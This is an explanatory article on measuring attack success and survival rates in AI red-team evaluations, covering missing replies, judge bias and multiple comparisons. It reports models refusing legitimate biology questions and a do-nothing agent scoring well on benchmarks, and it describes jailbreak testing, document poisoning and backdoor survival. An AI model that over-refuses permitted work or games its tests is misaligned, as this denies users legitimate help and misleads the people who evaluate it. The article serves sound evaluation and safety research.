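# Reporting success and survival rates in adversarial evaluations of AI models: missing results, clamped estimates and multiple comparisons

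## What a success rate and a survival rate measure

In an adversarial evaluation, people or automated programs try to get an AI model to do something it should refuse, and count how often they succeed. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and researchers use them to compare models or to check whether a new safeguard works. Reports usually give the result as a single percentage, the attack success rate (ASR). Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the usual name for this kind of testing, and found that 66 of them reported an ASR. Other papers report the opposite figure, how often the safe behaviour survived.

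### From a request to a percentage

An adversarial evaluation starts with a list of requests, such as an instruction to write a fake news story. An attack changes the request to try to get past the model's refusals. The target model replies, and a judge decides whether the reply counts as a success for the attacker. The judge can be a person, but more often it is a classifier (a model trained to flag harmful text) or a general-purpose language model with written instructions. A trial is one run of one attack on one request against one target model, and it ends in success, failure, or no result.

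*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports a full run on eight models for MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. The team sent each model 264 unaltered requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, along with versions transformed by a set of jailbreaks (prompts crafted to bypass a model's safeguards). A group of language models, calibrated against human raters, judged the replies. Unsafe replies rose from 11.08% on the unaltered requests to 18.65% under attack. Without the unaltered requests for comparison, a reader would attribute the whole 18.65% to the attacks.

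An attack success rate (ASR) is the number of successes divided by the number of trials. When the attacker gets several tries at each request, it is the share of requests on which at least one try succeeded. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences for language models, writes the rate as $ASR_{a,d}(M,S,J)$. It depends on the attack $a$, the defence $d$, the model $M$, the sample of prompts $S$ and the judge $J$.

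A system can have a very low ASR and no longer be useful, because an attack counts as a failure whenever the attacker does not get what they wanted, even if the system just refused a harmless request. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), a thesis on protecting a document-search system from planted false documents, describes a defence that met the thesis's target for a low ASR by refusing most queries, which lowered accuracy on clean queries by 58 to 74 points.

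### Survival and retention

The survival rate is the share of requests on which the safe behaviour still holds after a stated number of attempts. The idea comes from medicine, where researchers follow patients for, say, three years and report how many are still alive. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of AI agents that help with illicit tasks, counts how many attack strategies in a series the agent withstands before one works. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), on models that handle images as well as text, counts turns of conversation. A dialogue fails at the first turn where its safety score drops below a threshold, and the test stops after ten turns. If a dialogue is still safe at that point, the researchers know only that it has not failed yet, and statisticians call such an observation censored.

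It is tempting to get survival by subtracting the ASR from one. Suppose every request gets $k$ attempts and every attempt yields a verdict. Then each request either fell at least once or never fell, and

$$\text{survival}(k) = 1 - \text{ASR}(k).$$

If some trials have no result, one minus the success rate includes those trials as well as the failures. *RvB* (2026), a paper on hardening AI systems through repeated rounds of attack and repair, defines its "defense success rate" as one minus the attack success rate (ASR) over all harmful samples. Under that formula, a lost reply counts as a successful defence unless someone removes it first.

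The number of attempts has to match too. An ASR of 12% on one attempt means 88% survival after one attempt, but it doesn't determine survival after ten. Survival would still be 88% if attacks always succeeded on the same 12% of requests and never on the rest. It would be about 28% if every request had an independent 12% chance of a successful attack on each attempt ($0.88^{10} \approx 0.28$).

A retention ratio is a rate after some change divided by the same rate before it. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), for example, compares two safety-trained models before and after further training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One model refused 60.6% of harmful requests before and 16.2% after, a retention ratio of 0.27. The other, trained with the paper's own method, NEST, went from 67.7% to 34.2%, a ratio of 0.51. Some papers also call this kind of ratio survival, which could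 lead readers to think the NEST model still refused 51% of harmful requests, when it refused only 34.2%. Unlike a survival rate, a retention ratio can exceed 1, which happens if the behaviour becomes more common after the change.

Papers also differ in what "survival" refers to. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (Li, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2023) measures the survival of the attack, so high survival is bad, whereas it is good in almost all other uses of the term. The attack is a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted through poisoned training data, and its "survivability" is the number of later model updates during which its success rate stays above a chosen threshold.

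### An example with 200 requests

Suppose a team has 200 harmful requests and a new safeguard to test. It tries each request once without the safeguard and once with it. Without the safeguard, 24 attacks succeed, 176 fail, and every trial gives a result. With it, 6 succeed and 154 fail, and 40 replies come back empty. An empty reply has no visible text. It may come from a refusal, a filter, a length limit or a technical error, and the team does not know which. Because it used the same requests both times, it can line up the outcomes:

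| | Success with safeguard | Failure with safeguard | Empty reply with safeguard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Success without safeguard** | 3 | 16 | 5 | 24 |
| **Failure without safeguard** | 3 | 138 | 35 | 176 |
| **Total** | 6 | 154 | 40 | 200 |

These counts allow several claims, all arithmetically correct. The team could report that attack success fell from 12% to 3%, or that it is 3.75% with the safeguard if empty replies are left out. It could also claim that the safeguard stopped 16 of 19 successful attacks. A critic could reply that confirmed safe behaviour dropped from 88% of requests to 77%.

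The claim about 16 of 19 leaves out the three requests on which the attack succeeded *only* with the safeguard in place. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026), which examines defences for systems that answer from retrieved documents, counts the attacks a defence stops (prevention) separately from those that succeed only when the defence is in place (introduction). It criticises the usual measure of a defence's success for counting only prevention.

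### The true rate and the estimate

The team running this test wants to know how often the attack would succeed on requests of this kind in general, not just on these 200. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this the attack success probability and treat the ASR as an estimate of it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, likewise assumes that the questions in a test are drawn at random from a much larger, unseen population.

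The "true rate" can change even when the model stays the same. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) points out that a harm rate also depends on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and how the team draws its sample.

An estimate can miss the true rate through random error or through bias. Random error comes from the luck of the draw. Another 200 requests from the same source might have produced 19 successes, or 29. For a rate $\hat p$ from $n$ independent trials, the usual measure of this scatter is the standard error,

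$$SE = \sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}.$$

With 24 successes in 200 it comes to about 2.3 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7.5% to 16.5%. The 95% describes the method: if the team repeated the whole test many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate. Any single interval either contains it or does not. Four times as many requests would halve the width. (The formula is adequate at 24 successes but breaks down near zero, where a test with no successes at all would get a standard error of nothing.)

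Bias pushes the result in one direction however many trials the team runs, and the judge is a common source of it. Wan and colleagues ran several automated judges on the same 520 replies from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. A human annotator counted 26 successes, or 5.0%. The classifier from HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, missed 16 of them and gave a rate of 1.9%. OpenAI's moderation classifier gave 7.7%, partly because it flagged 34 replies that the annotator had not counted, most of them refusals. The annotator was one of the researchers and applied a single written criterion, so 5.0% is a reference point rather than a definitive rate. Because both classifiers judged the same replies, sampling luck cannot explain the fourfold difference between their rates.

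Chouldechova and colleagues put the effect in a formula. If the true rate is $\alpha$, and the judge recognises a share TPR of real successes but also flags a share FPR of failures, the ASR will on average be

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

If the true rate is 3% and a judge catches 90% of successes but wrongly flags 2% of failures, the expected ASR is 4.6%, about 1.5 times the true rate. When successes are rare, even a low false-positive rate can inflate the ASR substantially because it applies to so many failures. More requests would narrow the interval around 4.6% but wouldn't correct the error.

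The standard error also assumes that trials are independent, meaning that once you know the overall rate, knowing one outcome doesn't help you predict another. Trying the same request repeatedly, or testing many variants of it, breaks this assumption. If the team had tried 20 requests ten times each, it would still have 200 trials. But if each request always gave the same outcome, there would be only 20 independent pieces of evidence, and the margin around 12% would be about 14 points instead of 4.5. Real cases fall in between. Miller reports that accounting for shared passages in DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, made the standard error about three times as large.

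An ordinary confidence interval covers only random error. Maple and colleagues did not publish each model's figures by type of harm, partly because any margin of error they could compute would have reflected sampling alone and left out their automated judge's errors.

### Three errors

Recording an unmeasured trial as zero turns the example's 40 empty replies into 40 failed attacks and produces the 3% headline. This mistake is easy to build into software. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, found a version of it in their own code for testing models on disguised text. When the program could not tell whether a model had decoded a prompt, it stored "false", the same value it used when the model had failed. They fixed this by adding a third value. Of the twelve defects they list, six made models look safer than they were. They explain, persuasively, that a broken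 safety test returns "no attack succeeded" by default, and that people don't look for bugs when the result is good. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a paper on training models to refuse selectively, reports more than 100 missing score files for each of three benchmarks. It shows the affected results only where scores exist, which is better than counting the missing ones as zero.

**Clamping** means replacing a value below 0 with 0, or a value above 1 with 1. A simple proportion of trials cannot fall outside that range, but a figure calculated by subtraction or correction can. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines how much of a system's refusing is done by its safety filter. In 4 of 20 test conditions, subtracting the harmful replies and the refusals from the total gives a negative number for the replies that were neither, because separate judges scored harm and refusal and some replies were counted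 as both. Clamping that number to 0 would have hidden the double counting. The paper instead counts each outcome directly.

Ignoring the number of comparisons can make chance differences look like real effects. The MLCommons benchmark covers eight models and eleven kinds of harm, which allows 88 separate comparisons of plain requests with attacked ones. If the attacks changed nothing, and each comparison had a 5% risk of a false alarm, four or five would still appear to show an effect. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, re-analysed a public ranking of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

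## Recording each trial as success, failure or not measured

The 40 empty replies in the example are evidence about the safeguard if they were refusals, but not if a server was too busy to answer. To find out, the team needs the information returned with each reply, including a finish reason (a short code for why the model stopped writing), a count of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), an error status and, with some providers, a separate field for refusals.

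### What can lie behind an empty reply

The usual causes produce different log entries, though field names vary between providers. In the last column, "failure" means the attack failed.

| Cause | Trace in the log | What it is a fact about | State to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal in a separate field | Refusal field filled, or a refusal finish reason | The model or the provider's safeguards | Failure |
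| Provider's filter | Filter event on the request or the reply | The deployed system | Failure for the system; not measured for the model alone |
| Token limit reached before any visible text | Finish reason names the limit | The test's settings, or the system if it has the same limit | Not measured, unless the system has the same limit |
| Timeout or rate limit | Error status, no finish reason | The test equipment | Not measured |
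| Parser failure | Raw reply present, parsed reply missing | The test equipment | Not measured until someone rereads the raw reply |
| Crashed judge | Reply present, verdict missing | The test equipment | Not measured until a judge reads the saved reply |

A program that reads only the text of a model's reply can easily miss a refusal. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) tested how safeguards change AI models' answers to biology questions. The requests went through a gateway, a service that passes them on to several providers, which returned refusals as empty text plus a refusal code. Mahato's client, the program that sends requests and stores replies, read only the text. Mahato stopped one start-up run after four prompts and another after two, set both outputs aside, corrected the rule for handling replies and began again from zero. While looking for the fault, Mahato checked finish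 reasons and missing replies but no answers or scores, so the results could not influence the new rule.

Finding this after six prompts kept the problem out of the main collection, which ended with 22,128 rows, of which 5,490 were refusals by the provider and only 66 were missing. With the original client, a quarter of the data would have looked missing, and the loss would have been uneven across models. On legitimate biology questions, the refusal rate was 33.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 32.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and zero for Gemini 3.5 Flash and o4-mini. Dropping the blank rows would have removed the evidence that the two Claude models were refusing legitimate questions.

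Either the provider or an added safeguard can stop a request. Mahato counts refusal codes and input-filter events as "provider refusals" and records anything an added safeguard does later separately. This distinction changed the study's conclusion about two safeguards used with Claude Opus 4.5. The system blocked all 47 risky prompts and fewer than half of the 47 harmless prompts on matching topics, which made the added safeguards appear to work well, but the provider had blocked all the risky prompts before they reached those safeguards. The 47 risky prompts therefore count as failed attacks in a claim about the whole system, but as not measured in a claim about the added safeguards.

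A model that reasons at length can use up its token limit before it writes anything visible. In a later part of Mahato's study, 168 of 3,372 rows had no outcome, and every missing generation had hit a limit of 8,192 tokens on its second attempt. LAB-Bench, a set of ordinary laboratory research tasks, accounted for 147 of those rows (about 20% of its total), and RefusalBench, a set built to test refusals, accounted for 21 (about 2.5%). Someone who read the missing outcomes as refusals would have concluded that the model refuses routine lab work about eight times as often as it refuses prompts designed to test refusal.

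If a trial reaches the token limit without producing an answer, and the product runs with the same limit, an attacker would get nothing from the product either. But if the testers chose the limit to save money, the model might have given a harmful answer with a higher one. A limit can also cut a reply off in the middle, and a judge may then score it as a non-answer. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues set their limit based on the longest replies in a pilot run.

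Timeouts and rate limits are simpler, because no reply arrives and the error status shows why. A gateway timeout interrupted Mahato's second study after 843 draft answers, and 59 calls in a later study hit rate limits. After the timeout, Mahato's software retried only the missing items, with the same settings, and both collections reached their planned size. Retries need a rule fixed in advance, because some blanks may be refusals in a field the team does not read. If the team resends those until text comes back, the attacker gets extra, uncounted attempts.

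Parser failures happen after a good reply has arrived. One of Mahato's programs stopped while reloading its results because a valid reply contained an unusual Unicode character, which the program treated as a line ending. The repair changed only how the program read the file. If the program had skipped unreadable lines instead of stopping, it would have lost the reply without anyone noticing.

Malformed output can come from the system being tested as well as from the tools used to measure it. Mahato also tested "moderators", language models that read a draft answer and decide whether to allow it, add a warning, cut parts or refuse. They had to return the decision in JSON, a structured text format. When a Claude model moderated the Opus 4.5 drafts, 149 of its 240 outputs broke the format, and all 91 readable decisions were "allow". Under a rule fixed beforehand, malformed output on a legitimate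 question counted as an intervention. The study therefore recorded interventions on 61.7% of ordinary lab tasks in its test set, all because of malformed output. The rule makes sense because the moderator was part of the system under test, and a safeguard has failed if its output can't be read. But without the separate count of malformed outputs, which Mahato does report, a reader would think the moderator was overcautious. If the same model had served only as a judge, the 149 trials would have counted as not measured.

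In agent evaluations, whether a formatting error affects the result can depend on the software around the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) examined τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that comes with four interchangeable programs for connecting a model to its tools. One program ends the task when a tool request contains malformed JSON, while another lets the agent continue.

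Judges can also fail to answer. Zhang and colleagues asked two other language models to check their judge's labels on 200 replies, and one of the two declined to label 27 of them. It declined 20% of the replies to harmful requests and 8% of the replies to harmless ones, so the missing labels were concentrated in the part of the data that a safety test is about. They excluded the 27 and reported the imbalance. If the team has saved the target's replies, it can run another judge on them later without querying the target again. (A judge that returns a verdict, but the wrong one, is a separate problem that no log field will reveal.)

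### Three states and a reason code

A trial should count as a failure only if the log shows that the attack failed. The evidence can be a readable reply that the judge found harmless, a refusal code or a filter event. A success requires a reply that the judge found harmful. All other trials should be recorded as not measured, with a code for the reason.

A few ordinary lines of code can do the opposite without anyone having decided on it:

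```python
attack_succeeded = False
reply = send(request)
if reply.text:
    attack_succeeded = judge(reply.text)
results.append(attack_succeeded)
```

When the reply is empty, the program skips the judge and stores the `False` from the first line. In the example, 40 of the 194 `False` values would come from empty replies. Nothing crashes, and no single line looks wrong. A safer version starts from "not measured" and changes the state only on evidence:

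```python
state, reason = "not_measured", "unknown"
reply = send(request)
if reply.text:
    verdict = judge(reply.text)
    if verdict == "harmful":
        state, reason = "success", "judged"
    elif verdict == "harmless":
        state, reason = "failure", "judged"
    else:
        reason = "judge_error"
elif reply.refused:
    state, reason = "failure", "refusal_field"
elif reply.filtered:
    state, reason = "failure", "provider_filter"
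elif reply.hit_token_limit:
    reason = "token_limit"
elif reply.error:
    reason = "connection_error"
results.append((state, reason))
```

Any text goes to the judge first, because a filter can cut off a reply after something harmful has appeared. The states are recorded as words because Python's usual marker for a missing value, `None`, counts as false in a condition, so a later line such as `if not attack_succeeded` would count unmeasured trials as failures. Unmeasured trials also become failures if an error handler returns 0 or an analyst fills empty spreadsheet cells with zeros.

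In Zhang and colleagues' pipeline, the value wrongly stored as "false" helped decide whether a model counted as having decoded a disguised text, and they report that a whole band of results came from that default. Later, when they had not measured how well the models understood the disguised *harmless* requests, they stored nothing, having learned from the earlier mistake. A reader then asked whether the models refused those requests simply because they understood them less well. Zhang and colleagues could not tell from their records, so they ran all four models again. Understanding differed by no more than 0.02 between harmful and harmless requests in 15 of 16 comparisons.

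Evaluations of agents also need to distinguish how a run ended from whether its result was right. *When Agents Fail* (2026), which tries to separate a model's failures from those of the software around it, records the two independently. On its software-repair tasks, a run can end normally with or without a patch (a proposed change to the code). The handover to the scoring program is valid only if that program can apply the patch. A wrong patch that applies cleanly is therefore an ordinary failure, while a patch that cannot be applied is recorded as a handover problem.

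The team can't do any of this if it keeps only the final percentages. For every reply, Mahato stored the model requested, the model that answered, the time, the finish reason, the token use, the number of attempts and the delay. The team should also store the raw reply and the judge's raw output. Each outcome also has to be recorded with its request. Zhang and colleagues kept item-by-item verdicts for only one of their three conditions, so they could not match the same request across conditions, as the table in the 200-request example does, and had to report wider intervals than matching would have given.

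### Twelve defects in one pipeline

That loss is one of twelve defects that Zhang and colleagues list. Several concern a "probe", a small model trained to read information from the target model's internal activity.

| | Defect | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No refusal rate on undisguised text to compare with | Looked safer |
| 2 | No harmless requests in disguise | Looked safer |
| 3 | Attack judge counted almost anything other than a refusal as a success | Looked less safe |
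| 4 | Refusal judge counted replies that only repeated the input as refusals | Looked safer |
| 5 | Harmful requests were longer, so a probe could score above chance on length alone | Affected the probe |
| 6 | A statistically significant probe result passed for a valid one | Affected the probe |
| 7 | Unmeasured value stored as "false" | Looked safer |
| 8 | Exact-match rule scored near-perfect decodings as failures | Looked safer |
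| 9 | Probe trained and tested on the same items | Overstated the probe's accuracy |
| 10 | A required check never ran on one set of results | Looked safer |
| 11 | No measure of how well models understood disguised harmless requests | Missing record |
| 12 | Item-by-item verdicts kept for one condition of three | Missing record |

Defect 4 shows that a reply can contain text and still be as uninformative as a blank. Models often answered a disguised request by repeating it. Zhang and colleagues gave their judge 1,500 items containing only disguised text, and it labelled every one a refusal because its instructions were to count repetition as refusal. They then introduced a check that recalculates each result without such replies and withholds the result if it changes too much. They forgot to apply the check to one table (defect 10), and when they did, it rejected four of the nine results.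 Correcting the matching rule behind defect 8 changed 328 results from "could not decode" to "decoded" and none the other way.

The tally of six against one comes from a single project, and Zhang and colleagues assigned the directions themselves. Defects 1 and 2 also consist of missing comparisons, where the recorded numbers were correct but easy to misinterpret. In a test that scores something other than refusal, the same recording errors could bias the results in the opposite direction.

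### When doing nothing counts as success

τ-bench shows the error in a test of ability. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, gave AI agents customer-service tasks with simulated customers, a set of tools and a company policy. To score a task, they compare the database at the end of the conversation with the state it should be in.

For some tasks, the correct final state is the same as the starting one. For example, if a customer asks to cancel a non-refundable flight and get a refund, the agent should look up the booking and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that quits immediately also leaves it unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) reports that a do-nothing agent scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6.0% on the retail tasks.

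Repeating the tasks doesn't expose the do-nothing agent. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of consistency called pass^k, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts. The best agents they tested scored below 25% on the retail tasks with $k = 8$. The do-nothing agent does the same thing every time, so it scores 38% on the airline tasks for any $k$.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* confirmed the fault with a different method, feeding recorded runs to the benchmark's official scoring program without calling any model. An empty run passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks (4.3%), a little below the figure from Zhu and colleagues. The program gave full marks to a run known to be good, and zero both to the same run with one database entry corrupted and to a run with a wrong answer. The fault is therefore confined to tasks on which doing nothing produces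 the right result.

To fix such a task, the test has to require output that only a working agent would produce, such as a record of the booking lookup and a message declining the refund. Requiring just any text is too weak. Zhu and colleagues note that if the required text is trivial, like "4", an agent can pass by replying at random or printing all the data it has. Subtracting 38 points from old scores would not correct them, because a competent agent may have passed the same tasks by doing them correctly.

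The problem is worse when testing an agent against attacks. The safe outcome is nearly always that nothing harmful happens, so an agent that crashes on startup would get a perfect safety score.

### The same blank can help or hurt a model

Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, tested language models as content moderators. One task was to list every violation in each of 1,400 texts. Another was to apply four different sets of platform rules to 2,000 texts. OpenAI's open-weight models GPT-oss 120B and GPT-oss 20B often returned an empty reply or, less often, a stock refusal. On the first task this happened 816 times with the larger model (58.3%) and 1,286 times with the smaller one (91.9%). On the second task the rates ranged from 12.7% to 45.6% for the larger model and from 32.9% to 93.8% for the smaller one, depending on the rules. Dong and colleagues left both models out of their main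 comparison and reported the counts in an appendix.

They attribute the blanks to the models' safety training, which made them react to offensive material. That may be right, but offensive texts can't explain all the blanks. Only 980 of the 1,400 texts contained a violation. Even if the smaller model had failed on all of those, another 306 failures must have been on the 420 harmless texts. In the second task, the texts stayed the same while the rules changed, and the smaller model's rate dropped from about 94% under three sets of rules to 33% under the fourth, which was for a coding forum. Something in the instructions or the setup caused most of that drop. Safety training could make a model react to instructions as well as to texts, but a token limit could also produce blanks at different rates under different instructions. The appendix counts empty replies and written refusals together;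 separate counts by finish reason would help distinguish these explanations.

Leaving the models out was better than scoring their blank responses. The benchmark's measures include "safety accuracy", the share of harmless texts on which a model lists no violation, and "coverage", the average share of real violations that it finds. If a parser reads a blank response as an empty list, a model that never answers gets 100% for safety accuracy and 0% for coverage.

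The effect of a blank depends on what the test counts:

| What the test counts | What a blank becomes by default | How the model looks |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | No success | Safer |
| Written refusals of harmful requests | No refusal | Less safe |
| Written refusals of harmless requests | No refusal | More helpful |
| Correct answers | Wrong answer | Less capable |
| Tasks that should leave things unchanged | Success | More capable |

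Differences in how providers report refusals can distort comparisons between their models. Suppose two models refuse equally often, but one writes its refusals in the response text and the other's provider sends them in a separate field. A test that searches the text for refusals would find many for the first model and hardly any for the second.

### Checks that expose the error

The easiest check is to replace the target model with a stand-in that always returns a blank, then run the whole pipeline. The 200 requests should produce no successes, no failures and 200 trials not measured. If the output is "0% attack success" instead, the pipeline has a false default somewhere. A second run with a stand-in that repeats each request back would catch the problem that Zhang and colleagues had with echoes.

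A pipeline that never records a success would pass that check if it handled blanks properly, so the team also needs to test it with a known success. The team can send a saved reply that people have already agreed is a successful attack through the same path as a live reply. If the result isn't "success", there is a fault somewhere between the client and the final table. Feeding the reply in at the client, rather than giving it straight to the judge, also tests the parser and the storage.

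Harmless control requests should go through the same attack with the same settings. When Zhang and colleagues did this, Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of both the disguised harmful requests and the disguised harmless ones, while Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones. Llama refused almost everything in that format, so its slightly higher refusal rate on harmful requests is not good evidence that it is safer. Similarly, if harmless requests come back empty as often as harmful ones, the empty responses are no evidence that the model recognised harm. Reason codes are needed to distinguish blanket refusal from a broken connection, because the control can't separate the two.

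Finally, the team should count the blanks separately for each model, attack, safeguard and type of request, because an overall figure can hide where they are concentrated. In one part of Mahato's study, 6.5% of a moderator's outputs on o4-mini's answers were malformed overall, but 23.4% were malformed for answers to the risky prompts. The count also has to cover every dataset. Mahato had required usable results on at least 114 of 120 LAB-Bench tasks, but the run that kept hitting the token limit produced only 94. The analysis program still marked that run complete at first, because one branch of the code checked a different dataset.

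In the 200-request example, all 40 blanks come from the trials with the safeguard. Recorded successes fell by only 18, so the blanks could include enough successful attacks to cancel the improvement. The team kept only the text of the replies, so all 40 have to stay "not measured". It still has to decide whether to divide the 6 successes by 200 or by 160.

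## Calculating a rate when some trials have no result

Counting the example's 40 trials with no result as failed attacks gives a success rate of 6/200, or 3.0%, which assumes that none of them would have succeeded. Dropping them gives 6/160, or 3.75%, which assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the other 160.

Without an assumption, the team can only say what the rate could have been. If $s$ attacks succeeded and $m$ of $n$ planned trials have no result, the success rate over all $n$ trials lies between

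$$\frac{s}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{s+m}{n}.$$

In the example, the bounds are 6/200 and 46/200, or 3% and 23%, and both simple figures are at the bottom of that range. The gap between the bounds equals the share of trials with no result, here 20 percentage points. Running more trials doesn't narrow the gap if the same share of results is missing, so 2,000 trials with 400 missing results would also have a 20-point gap.

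The attack succeeded 24 times without the safeguard, so the bounds allow anything from a fall of 9 percentage points to a rise of 11. A more useful figure is the number of blanks that would have to be successes for the benefit to vanish, which is 24 − 6 = 18, or 45% of the 40. The team and its critics can then debate whether 45% of the blanks could be successful attacks when fewer than 4% of the measured trials were.

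### What the run without the safeguard reveals

Without the safeguard, the attack succeeded on 5 of the 40 requests that later came back blank (12.5%) and on 19 of the other 160 (11.9%). These rates are close, so dropping the blanks does not make the remaining set unusually hard to attack. On the 160 requests with a result both times, attack success fell from 11.9% to 3.75%. The team would get nearly the same drop, from 12% to 3.75%, by comparing all 200 requests without the safeguard to the 160 that had a result with it.

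The earlier results also allow a guess at the missing ones, which statisticians call imputation. Among the measured requests, 3 of the 19 attacks that had worked before worked again, and 3 of the 141 that had failed before now succeeded. Applying those rates to the blanks gives

$$5\times\tfrac{3}{19} + 35\times\tfrac{3}{141} \approx 1.5$$

extra successes, and a rate of about 3.8%. The same calculation makes the break-even count look far away. Even if all 5 earlier successes had succeeded again, 13 of the other 35 blanks would have to be new successes. That is 37%, compared with 2% among the measured requests.

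This settles the matter only if the blanks were accidents, because the 5 in 40 describes how the requests behave without the safeguard, and every blank appeared with it. Whenever an attack works, the safeguarded model might plan its harmful answer at such length that it reaches its token limit before writing anything visible. Many of the blanks would then be successes that a higher limit would have revealed, and the results without the safeguard would be the same. To rule this out, the team needs evidence about the blanks themselves, such as finish reasons or the outcome of a rerun.

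### Missing at random, and not at random

If a server drops one request in five regardless of content, the lost trials are a random sample of all the trials. Excluding them makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Statisticians call such data "missing completely at random".

Often the loss depends on something the team has recorded, such as the length of the request. The data still count as "missing at random" if, among requests of the same length, the lost trials would have succeeded as often as the ones that remain. The term is confusing because the loss does follow a pattern, but the team can correct for it by calculating a success rate for each length and averaging the rates, weighting each by that length's share of all trials, including the lost ones.

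Data are *missing not at random* if successes and failures have different chances of going missing even among trials with the same recorded characteristics. Reweighting the remaining trials can't correct for this, and the recorded results can't show whether it has happened, because checking would require the missing results.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, faced this problem in a test that involved no attacks. They gave 8,640 tasks, such as choosing an apartment for a group, to GPT-oss 120B to see whether it could tell when to act and when to ask a question first. A token limit cut off 185 answers, 149 of them on the largest tasks. The limit cut off 5.17% of answers on the largest tasks and 0.03% on the smallest. Li and colleagues conclude that the complete answers are not an unbiased substitute for the whole set.

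Their figures for half of the tasks are enough to try the correction. Among complete answers, accuracy was 84.3% on the smallest tasks, 86.4% on the middle ones and 85.4% on the largest. With each size given its original weight, accuracy is 85.4%, the same as when the missing answers are dropped without correction. Size strongly affected which answers went missing but barely affected accuracy, so correcting for it does not change the result. The model may still have run out of tokens on the particular large tasks it was getting wrong, and correcting for size would not detect that.

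In adversarial tests, refusals, filters and length limits rarely cause random losses, because each of them depends on the content. They also don't all bias the result in the same direction:

- A refusal that the client program fails to read is a failed attack. Dropping such trials makes the attack look more successful than it was.
- A filter on replies removes text that looks harmful. Dropping those trials makes the model behind the filter look safer than it is.
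- A filter on requests removes the ones that look most dangerous. The model might have refused these more often than the rest, or it might have relied on the filter and refused them less.
- A length limit removes long replies. A detailed harmful answer is usually longer than a refusal, so successes are more likely to go missing.

Parsers can also miss some answers more often than others. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked twelve models for yes-or-no judgments after a series of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers, to see whether a model's earlier verdicts influence its next one. The first version of the parser recognised "no" better than "yes" and missed some "yes" answers in the comparison condition, which had no earlier conversation. This made the effect look smaller. With a parser that treated both answers alike, the measured effect on the same data rose from 0.14 to 0.17 standard deviations.

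All the missing results in the example come from trials with the safeguard, so the safeguard or the way the team ran those trials caused them. Equal shares of missing results with and without the safeguard would be encouraging but wouldn't prove that the losses were harmless, since one group of trials could be losing refusals while the other lost successes.

### The deployed system or the model

When a filter blocks an attack, the attack has failed against the deployed system, but the trial gives no result for the model behind the filter. A study can therefore count blocked attacks as failures to calculate the system's rate, or exclude them to calculate the model's.

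*BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) reports the success rate both with and without blocked requests. Zhu and colleagues sent each of five AI systems 480 requests for sensitive biomedical information, disguised as academic writing, historical research and so on. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained detailed technical information. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 103 such replies, and OpenAI's filters blocked 93 requests. The main analysis counts blocked requests as safe outcomes, because the study tests deployed systems, and gives a success rate of 21.5% (103 of 480). Excluding the blocked requests, the rate is 26.6% (103 of 387).

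GPT-5.6 Sol comes second of the five on either figure, behind Claude Sonnet 5 at 9.2% and ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 36.7%. But 26.6% is not a reliable estimate of the model's rate with the filter switched off, because the 93 blocked requests are unlikely to be typical. If the model had given a detailed answer to all of them, its rate would be 40.8%, worse than Gemini's. If it had done so for 73 of them, the two would tie. So the results show clearly that OpenAI's *system* gave away less than Google's on these requests, but they support the same claim about the *model* only if it would have withheld the details on at least 21 of the 93.

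*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) also uses different denominators for two measures. The researchers gave AI agents 61 legitimate biology tasks and 46 that concealed a hazard. To calculate the refusal rate, they added the model's refusals to the provider's blocks and divided by all attempts. Separately, they asked each agent to judge whether a task should be accepted or refused. They scored these judgments using only the runs in which the agent returned a valid decision, because a blocked agent has made no judgment to score.

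The choice of denominator changes the model's refusal rate in that second part. With one version of the surrounding software, 60% of the legitimate tasks given to GPT-5.5 ended in a refusal. The provider's filter blocked 40% of the tasks, and the model refused another 20%. Since only 60% of the tasks reached the model, it refused a third of the tasks it received.

Wintermute and colleagues count runs that produced nothing usable as not blocked, which applied to 509 of their 5,136 runs (about 10%). Unlike most rules for missing results, this one makes a system look less safe on the hazardous tasks and more helpful on the legitimate ones. The lowest refusal rates were 1% on hazardous tasks and 7% on legitimate ones. If many of the unusable runs came from the systems with the lowest rates, those systems' true refusal rates could be several times higher.

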